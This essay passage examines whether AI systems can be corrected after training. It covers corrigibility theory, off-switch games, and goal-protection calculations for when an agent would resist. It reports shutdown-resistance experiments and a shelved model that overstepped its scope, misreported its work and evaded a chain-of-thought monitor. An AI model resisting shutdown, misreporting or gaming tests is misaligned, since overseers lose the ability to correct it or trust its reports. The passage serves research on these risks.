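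Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that they could reverse the change by fine-tuning the affected model on a few hundred harmless examples. This is one of the clearest cases of late correction with little data. But the model had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the fine-tuning may have restored a character it already had. The result does not show that a few hundred examples could create concern in a model that had never had any.

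Early training has not yet protected models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their good documents did not prevent it, and they consider late methods the best available defences. One is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to behave badly in other situations. Another is to adjust the model's internal activity directly.

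### Adding self-other overlap

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to add something like empathy to a finished model. Like Wyrick's work on mirror neurons, their method is based on the overlap between how the brain represents oneself and others, which is greater in extreme altruists. It makes a model process statements about itself and about someone else more similarly.

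They used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the test, the model plays a thief who wants a valuable object, and a burglar called Bob asks which room it is in. The model deceives Bob if it points to the room with the cheap object. In training, it received pairs of prompts that differed only in who wanted the object and who was asking for a recommendation, the model itself or Bob. The training reduced

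D(A_self, A_other),

where the two A terms are the model's responses to the paired prompts and D measures how much they differ. For efficiency, the researchers compared only the final predictions of the next token, but the activity inside the model became more similar too. Since a thief has no reason to send himself to the wrong room, bringing the two responses together should make the model more honest with Bob.

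Each training run took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor. The model's score on a general test of ability fell slightly, from 7.29 to 7.16. The table shows how often the model deceived Bob.

| Scenario | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original burglary | 95.2% | 15.9% |
| Burglary with a new name and a reworded goal | 82.0% | 30.2% |
| Treasure hunt | 98.4% | 57.8% |
| Escape room | 100% | 94.6% |

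The effect was large in close variations on the burglary scenario but almost disappeared in the escape room scenario, so the model had not acquired a general disposition to be honest. Its honesty towards Bob also doesn't show that it was concerned for him, because it may have confused his request with its own.

A second experiment used two simulated agents with very small networks. The researchers rewarded one agent for luring the other to a false goal. After overlap training, the rewarded agent moved much like one that had never been rewarded for deceit, even though the researchers kept the reward for luring in place. They did not test whether the effect would last through longer training on that reward or through training on a different task.

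### Late corrections that carry over

The work on Claude shows that a correction can pass one test and still be too narrow. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to act unethically in situations much like those in their tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

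They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations, totaling 3 million tokens, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma and was not tempted itself. The model also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training, which suggests it had learned how to respond to familiar situations more than a general motive to behave well.

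*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, also reports broad effects. The researchers rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used for training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This answers the objection that late training affects only the cases it covers, but it doesn't establish what motivates the models' behavior.

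*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an automated search for late corrections. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The target models had between 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

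For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the results together, a method that failed completely on one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

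For all ten problems, the leading method improved the model's score on another test that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases they reduced bad behaviour in longer conversations designed to provoke it. Methods developed on only one test, however, did not generalise. The corrections were also far from complete, as the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs on sycophancy.

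Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. However, the early version had already received some training in good conduct before the experiment.

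These methods depend on knowing what to fix. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has measured. They also did not test whether their corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. New failures keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. A good score is also weaker evidence of safety if a model complies strategically during training.

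### The kind of retrofit that looks plausible

Further training has by far the most support of the four kinds of retrofit. It can change specified behaviour in models with billions to about 100 billion parameters, and the developers of Claude and ChatGPT report that it works on their commercial models too. Starting late does not prevent developers from teaching models of this size to refuse, to be more honest or to follow written principles. The evidence that late training can add a lasting motive is much weaker, but the evidence for early training is also weak. Fine-tuning on 164 examples overrode the motive that Baines and colleagues had instilled beforehand.

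The studies provide little evidence about changing the reward function of an agent that plans. Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits changes what training rewards, but it gives the model new habits rather than a new score to use in each decision. The studies also did not compare language models with a different design, such as a vulnerable machine, so the results cannot show whether the industry would need to replace its dominant design.

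Retraining from scratch is feasible for models the size of those that Sam and Tice and their colleagues used, but it would be a much bigger undertaking for the largest models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to pretraining data as potentially powerful, but warns that experiments with them can be expensive and prone to error, and that results come slowly. Discovering that an early choice was wrong therefore takes time and money. A developer working at the end of training can try dozens of versions in the time that Sonnet 5 took to train.

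Developers may also be able to combine early and late safety training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* proposes pretraining a small model for safety, then using it to teach other models by on-policy distillation, in which the student produces its own answers and learns to match the teacher's predictions at each step. If this works for large models, developers could build a safety property into a small, inexpensive model early in its training and add it to a large model late.

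## Whether a capable agent would resist being changed

The language models in those experiments had little power over their own training. Developers chose the data, ran the training and kept whichever copy they preferred. Premise 4 is that a more capable agent would have a reason to prevent such changes and might eventually have the means.

### Judging a change by present goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including a tendency to protect their goals, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains goal protection with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Because it still has its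 original goal when it decides, it chooses whichever option would lead to more paperclips, which is almost always to keep that goal.

The nursing-home robot would judge a new reward function in the same way. If its present R counts only turns completed per hour, it would see a plan to make R also count the patient's pain as a plan to work more slowly. The robot may fully understand that its makers always meant it to be gentle, but this knowledge is in P and does not affect how it scores the plan.

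Suppose that, by the robot's present goal, accepting the change is worth 10, because a gentler robot would still complete some turns. Successful resistance is worth 100. Failed resistance is worth 0, because the home would scrap the robot. If the chance of success is p, resisting has an expected value of 100p, so the robot resists when

100p > 10,

or when p exceeds 10%.

A robot that can only turn patients might have a p of 1%, and it would accept the change. If the home gave it control of the computer network, p might rise to 30%, and the robot would resist even though its goal was the same. Whether developers can correct an agent therefore depends on its power as well as its preferences, and they could lose the chance while its neural network is still easy to train. Developers have some control over that power because they decide what an agent can access. Häggström allows that an agent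 may accept a new goal under an ultimatum from a more powerful agent, and developers are in a similarly strong position while p is low.

An agent that would probably fail if it openly resisted change today may expect a better chance next year. Until then, a robot that cares for patients could turn them gently whenever staff were checking, so that they saw nothing to correct. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warn in *Corrigibility* that an agent might serve its programmers' intended goal only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. Post-training is particularly vulnerable to this tactic because it adjusts a model according to its answers. If a model already gives the answers its trainers want, for whatever reason, training has little to change.

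Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality alone does not require an agent to protect its goals. An agent that abandons a goal, they argue, does not thereby fail to pursue its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. Even if they are right, a planner that scores every possible future with its present reward function will protect that function because of how it works. Designers could instead build an agent that scores each future by the goals it would have at the time. Such an agent might accept correction readily, but it might also change its own goal to something trivially easy, such as counting every passing second as a completed turn.

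### Building an agent that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, which requires more than stopping an agent from acting on such an incentive. They define a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction and shutdown, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also preserve the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

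To make the problem manageable, the paper "Corrigibility" considers only a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the press. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. Until someone presses the button, the agent should do its normal job.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down works only if the reward is almost exactly right. Suppose the robot expects 100 points if it works undisturbed and *c* points if it shuts down on command, and there is a 50% chance that a nurse will press the button. If the robot hides the button, it loses 1 point of work but reduces the chance to 10%. Leaving the button alone is worth 50 + 0.5*c*, and hiding it is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1*c*, so the robot hides it if *c* is below 97.75. If the robot could instead frighten the nurse, losing 1 point of work but raising the chance to 90%,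 it would do so if *c* were above 100.25. The safe range between these values is narrow. It shrinks as the robot loses fewer points by manipulating the nurse, and it moves whenever the points the robot expects from working change.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, had proposed a way to adjust the reward automatically, called utility indifference. Let U_N be the agent's score for its normal work and U_S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f if somebody does, where

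f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses).

Because the term f compensates the agent for being shut down, the agent expects the same total utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. It therefore won't give up any of its work to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down on command. But it also won't give up any work to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button, because f compensates it for whatever it loses when they disobey.

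Utility indifference can also make an agent press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it does nothing, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score if the button is not pressed rises to 10. The agent then receives 10 in compensation on tails too. It gains by arranging to be shut down whenever things go badly, and an agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive to make people press it.

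None of the methods examined in "Corrigibility" met all five of the paper's conditions. The paper also rejects a list of penalties for deception and manipulation, because an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will search for ways to do so that the list does not cover, much as Byrnes's planner finds odd textures that fool a frozen network.

Later proposals have made progress on parts of the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of reward functions, including ones for truthfulness and avoiding irreversible acts, guarantees corrigibility in a simplified game. The proof takes the reward functions as given, so developers would still need a way to make a trained network pursue them.

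The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter life and only tries to do well in whatever time it has. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes small agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained this way in simple grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to extend a run. They did nearly as well as possible for each length of run and chose between lengths at random. Thorstad objects that choosing at random can be very wasteful. If a short run yielded 1 coin and a long one 50, such an agent would average 25.5 coins, while one that always chose the long run would get 50.

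Making an agent neutral about how long it runs also leaves part of the retrofit problem unsolved. A robot may run for just as long with a new reward function as with the old one, so an agent could be neutral about when it stops and still object to the change its developers want. This neutrality would help more if developers only wanted to delete the agent and train a replacement.

### Deferring out of uncertainty

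*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies a reason for an agent to prefer having an off switch. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot in the paper shares a human's goal but has to infer what that goal is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

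Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain way of turning a patient is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the patient in control, and she knows which case applies and stops only the harmful turn, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8, which is 4 more than acting at once.

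Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It gains because the human's decision is evidence about whether the action is good. If she pressed the button at random, the robot would have no reason to wait.

But the patient may make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the turn is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot should still wait as long as she errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% confident that the turn is good, however, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. Bypassing the person is sensible in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to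 preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch, but it is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot permanently unsure is a poor remedy, because a robot that knows too little about what people want can't do much for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that the robot might disable the off switch, gather information elsewhere and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites related work by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which a robot that acted on people's underlying preferences could serve them better than one that followed their literal orders. In such cases, designers have to give up some of the robot's value to keep it obedient.

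An agent may also bypass people because it knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has a program for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer is old or new, and the assistant knows whether the program suits old computers or new ones. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Program for old computers | Program for new computers |
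|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to agree only when the computer is new, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user is better off when the assistant sometimes acts without asking. Always deferring would be optimal if the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, but Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often.

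The off-switch game does not model the kind of agent that premise 4 is about. The game assumes that the robot's only goal is the human's good. A robot that instead wants to complete as many turns as possible learns nothing about its own goal when a patient reaches for the switch. The result applies once developers have given an agent the right goal and some uncertainty about what that goal involves. It does not show how to give that goal to an agent that already has a different one.

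### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad questions whether capable agents would resist shutdown in the situations that matter most, when it would prevent a catastrophe. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them together. An agent might also care about people's welfare or about respecting their requests. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when asked.

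Concern for people's requests raises the threshold in the worked case. Let *d* be the value the robot loses, by its own goals, if it defies a clear request. Successful resistance is now worth 100 − d and failure −d, so the robot resists when

p > (10 + d) / 100.

If *d* is 30, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. If *d* is 90 or more, resistance is never worthwhile. But a fixed reluctance to defy people protects them only while the agent has little to gain from resisting. If successful resistance were worth 1,000 before subtracting *d*, the threshold would be only 10% even with a *d* of 90.

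Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an agent can avoid the general drive to resist if it combines desires about the future with other desires, such as pride in its own honesty. He worries that desires about the future will overwhelm the others in the long run. For the robot, *d* would then shrink or the value of resisting would grow.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár give a mathematical reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown. They assume that training determines an agent's behaviour only in the situations it covered, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another, equally likely function. Under that second function, a patient enough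 agent would favour staying on. When there are many such states, agents that favour shutdown are rare.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training never included albino snakes. But generalisation can fail. Overlap training produced honesty in the burglary game, but little of it carried over to the escape room. How an agent responds to an unfamiliar attempt to correct it will depend on what it has learned about similar requests, and developers can include such requests in its training.

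His argument is more reassuring about catastrophes than about ordinary mistakes. A catastrophe would set back most goals, so many kinds of agent would have a reason to stop when urgently warned of one. But a robot that values speed has no such reason to stop when people want to make it turn patients more gently, unless it also values gentleness or obedience.

### How language models respond to shutdown

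Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, prevented the shutdown and continued working in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%.

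Google DeepMind researchers found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the strengthened instruction explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that their developers would erase them and replace them with a more capable system. This is hard to explain by a drive to survive or protect a goal, since the prospect of replacement should then have increased resistance. The resistance seems to have come from a conflict between an assigned task and an unclear order to stop.

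*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting requests to stop into records of programming work. When a model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator, it failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column counts requests that the researchers planted in files or query results the model read during its work. The model should have ignored these requests.

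| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Wrongly stopped at a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
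| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is caution about who is giving the order. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests but obeyed every request when it could check the signature, and planted requests almost never stopped it. Suspicion was also the most common reason models gave for not complying on these tasks, accounting for 38.6% of such cases.

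It is only part of the explanation. In another 22% of those cases, models put the task first. On recorded conversations with real developers, 60.8% of failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 checked one request, found it valid and still postponed stopping because it had not submitted its finished work. This is Omohundro's reasoning on a small scale, since stopping is a loss if the goal is to finish the task. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, and many failures came with no stated reason.

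Both experiments tested whether models would stop work when asked, but not whether they would accept new goals, so they test only part of premise 4. They also do not show that resistance rises steadily with capability. The most capable models resisted most in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, but several leading commercial models almost always obeyed signed requests in the later one. Developers had also trained all these models to follow instructions, and the results may reflect that training more than what a capable planner would do without it.

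### When the protected goal is a flawed kind of care

People who want to build concern into AI systems early rely on the mechanism behind premise 4. If a robot cares about its patients and someone tries to retrain it for speed, it will judge the retraining by its present concern for them and try to prevent it. Laukkonen and colleagues need something like this for their principles to sustain themselves once people can no longer enforce anything.

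An agent with a mistaken idea of how to care for people would resist correction for the same reason. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure what satisfies people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it is certain that satisfaction is the right aim, and it resists anyone who tries to turn it off because it could then no longer give people the drugs.

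A nursing-home robot with a similar flaw might sedate its patients so that they show no pain. If it values keeping the sedatives at 100 and giving them up at 10, it will resist correction at the same 10% chance of success as the robot that cared only about speed. It might be harder to correct, because a robot that looks after ten times as many patients has about ten times as much to protect, and this can outweigh a fixed reluctance to defy the staff. A vulnerable robot would also have its own survival to protect.

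The more effectively care instilled early protects the robot against bad influence, the harder it will be to revise if developers have misunderstood what care requires. A developer could reduce this danger by making the robot value people's right to correct it more than its own estimate of their welfare. But the robot would then also let people remove its concern for patients, so someone has to decide whose corrections it should accept. The models that most readily obeyed planted requests to stop had the same problem. A signature can confirm who sent an order, but the robot could still follow an unwise order from an authorised person.

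This defence would be weaker if an agent lost its early values, as Minai warns it might. He adds that an agent's real goals might be too complex for the agent to know, in which case it could not reliably recognise which changes threatened them. This would make it easier to correct flawed care in the agent, but the agent could also lose sound care more easily.

Minai also argues that even a robot attendant in a nursing home would need enough independence to cope without constant instruction. More independence may improve the robot's chance of successfully resisting changes. Developers who build in care early therefore have a reason to deny the robot access to its own weights, training data and off switch until they have seen how it treats patients in situations unlike its training. How long they can wait before committing to its design depends partly on their competitors.

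## Industrial lock-in, the time available and the case for waiting

Premise 5 is about the whole industry. Even if developers are free to delete a system and train another, they may only be able to afford to build the kind they already have.

### How light-water reactors won

Technological lock-in, as economists call it, happens when each use of a technology makes the next cheaper or more attractive, because manufacturers learn from experience and suppliers, repairers and training courses focus on the most common design. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that an inferior technology can become dominant this way if it gets an early lead.

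Suppose nursing homes can choose between a rough robot, worth 5 to each home, and a gentle one, worth 8. Each gains 0.1 in value for every robot of its kind already in use, because spare parts and trained staff become easier to find. If 40 homes buy the rough robot before the gentle one goes on sale, the rough robot is worth 9 to the next home and the gentle one is still worth 8. That home buys the rough robot too, and the gap grows. The gentle robot would be the better choice if both had sold equally well, but homes will keep buying the rough one once it leads by more than (8 − 5) / 0.1, or 30, robots.

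Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traces a real contest of this kind. In the early 1950s, engineers could cool a reactor with ordinary ("light") water, heavy water, gas or liquid metal, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest or safest power. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, which needed a compact reactor. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, its engineers knew the light-water design best. Manufacturers sold early plants at a loss because they expected costs to fall with experience. Light water became the standard in most countries, and France gave up its own gas-cooled design for it around 1970. Cowan argues that light water won largely because of its head start and may not have been the best design in the long run.

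The history of reactors also shows the limits of lock-in. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, and Britain built gas-cooled ones into the 1980s, so governments could maintain an alternative if they were willing to pay for it. Engineers also kept making the dominant light-water design safer. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and older light-water plants need powered pumps to remove it. Westinghouse's AP1000, a much later light-water design, can remove the heat for three days by gravity, evaporation and natural circulation. That improvement took decades, which AI developers may not have, but it did not require the industry to abandon light water.

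### Chips, tools and attention

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the central methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly for large tasks. Deep networks became popular only around 2012, after researchers began to train them on graphics chips developed for video games. Manufacturers have since designed chips specifically for the calculations in today's networks. A design that needs different calculations runs slowly on these chips, and because its results are poor, nobody has a reason to build a chip for it.

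Hooker's argument is a problem for some proposals for building in concern but barely affects others. Vulnerable machines would learn by acting, failing and recovering, and physical experience is slow to gather even with fast chips. Scientist AI, Bengio's predictor without goals, would run on the same hardware as a chatbot. According to Wiblin, it could keep today's network architectures, training algorithm and much of the training data, changing mainly the training objective and the format of the data.

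Bengio thinks the main obstacle to his design is that the companies are focused on other work. He told Wiblin that the leading companies are so afraid of falling behind that they concentrate on small improvements to the current method. They have the money to try another, he says, but it would also take people and new code. Wiblin adds that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to an unproven method could fall behind if the method failed. A company already behind would risk less and might overtake its rivals if the method worked, and Bengio finds this plausible.

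The evidence for premise 5 is therefore uneven. Competition discourages companies from trying any new design, but the investment in chips and tools mainly discourages designs that need different hardware or a different source of experience. It does little to discourage a new training objective or reward function.

### What a fresh start costs

Retraining from scratch remains the strongest objection to the claim that nobody can add concern later, and money alone does not rule it out. Training a Scientist AI comparable to the leading models would cost billions of dollars, according to Wiblin. LawZero had raised only about $35 million by April 2026, but the largest companies already spend billions.

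The time spent on retraining could matter more to a company than the money. If retraining takes six months, the company loses its lead to any rival less than six months behind. Bengio compares companies' temptation to cut corners on safety to a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did so after its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and after early tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security rules, and estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing as running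 them. These burdens are substantial, but a two-week pause is little evidence of whether a company would accept a delay of half a year.

A fresh start also leaves existing copies in place. A company can withdraw a model from everyone at once if it runs only on the company's computers, but if the weights have been published, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old model. Suppose 10,000 nursing homes run the rough robot's software on their own machines. The manufacturer can train a gentle successor, but only patients in homes that install it will benefit, and some managers may prefer the robot that completes more turns per hour. Other developers may also have trained models on the old model's answers, and those models may have learned some of its faults.

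The old network may still influence the new one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report released with the model in November 2026, discusses how an AI that helps with research could corrupt the training of later models. The examples thezvi quotes from it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* include an AI that alters test results, generates unsuitable training data or misleads researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm. This is a subtler way to block a correction than resisting shutdown, because the developers would believe they had started afresh. For the same reason, Bengio asks companies not to let an AI they do not trust design its successor.

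The company can avoid this problem by building the successor without using the old model, but it will then work more slowly than rivals who accept the risk. So retraining is most likely to succeed when a company finds the fault before releasing the weights or relying heavily on the model for research.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a decision like this in September 2026. The fault concerned scope, the limits of what a user has authorised a model to do.

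The company had apparently corrected the same fault in an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face hack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI reports changing GPT-6 Astra's training at many points, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so the improvement does not show whether early or late changes mattered more.

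On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on how it reported its work to users.

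At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had also stopped training its most capable models for a separate reason. An internal research model had exploited a faulty setting in September to get limited internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, after cutting off internet access for this training. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, nevertheless found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

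OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic a "heated battle" and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Seven weeks is very little time to pretrain, post-train and test a new flagship model, so OpenAI probably either reused an existing base model or began work on GPT-6.2 before it gave up on GPT-6.1. If it reused a base model, GPT-6.2 would be an example of further training, not retraining from scratch.

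It is hard to tell how well the correction worked. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such omissions resemble one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. But the passages compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1, so they do not show how much of that fault remained.

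The tests may also have become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises tests can score well without behaving well elsewhere. This is an inference, since a model that recognises a test may behave no differently, but it is a serious concern for anyone who plans to correct AI systems late. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 because the model failed its tests. If a later model passes them by recognising them, OpenAI may see no reason to retrain it, even if it still can.

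The episode is good evidence that a leading company can reject a nearly finished model despite commercial pressure and have a successor ready within weeks. OpenAI could do this comfortably because it had not yet released GPT-6.1 and had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. The episode is much weaker evidence that companies can replace a model's bad motive. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.1 overstepped its limits because of a lasting goal, and more ordinary explanations are possible, such as training that rewarded finished work too generously.

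### How long the window might stay open

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a scenario in which the first group to build brain-like AI has a lead of at most two years, and perhaps only months. The lead begins when that group succeeds, so it could be short even if success is decades away. Byrnes does not forecast when such an AI will appear.

Quick, small training runs would help both the first group and its rivals in this scenario. If each run took a week, a three-month lead would give the first group 13 attempts. But everyone else could build the same AI more easily too, with or without the correction. Byrnes thinks governments would have unprecedented difficulty tracking such small runs and would probably have to set up a strict system of control before the first group succeeded.

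The 13 attempts would be useful only if the group could learn from each one. A week may be enough time to train a network but not to find out whether it treats people well when it has power over them. The time needed for testing, rather than training, could therefore limit how many useful attempts the group gets.

According to Wiblin, critics of Bengio's Scientist AI design argue that it may arrive too late to matter because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio expects to spend the next year or two building and demonstrating it. If he then needs billions of dollars for a full-scale version, companies may already have handed much of their research to conventional AI systems.

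He replies that even a 1% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, so people should try every promising approach although none can guarantee success. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it does not address the critics' objection, because a project can be worth attempting and still be likely to finish late. His other reply is more relevant. He says a smaller Scientist AI could be useful sooner, as a guard for other companies' agents, and such a guard could still help if it arrived after companies had built their conventional models.

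Expert surveys do not settle how much time is available. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace's team also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date for that was 2116. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, so these forecasts may be outdated, but the 69-year gap between answers to two questions that sound nearly the same is still a reason to be cautious about any single date.

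None of these dates is a forecast of when correction will become impossible, and even a precise date for human-level AI would leave that uncertain. An agent with access to the right computers might be able to resist its developers before it can do every human job. An agent that surpasses people at every job might still accept correction, if its developers have trained it well and keep control of its weights.

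### Collingridge's dilemma

People who accept that correction becomes harder with time may still have reason to wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects every new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

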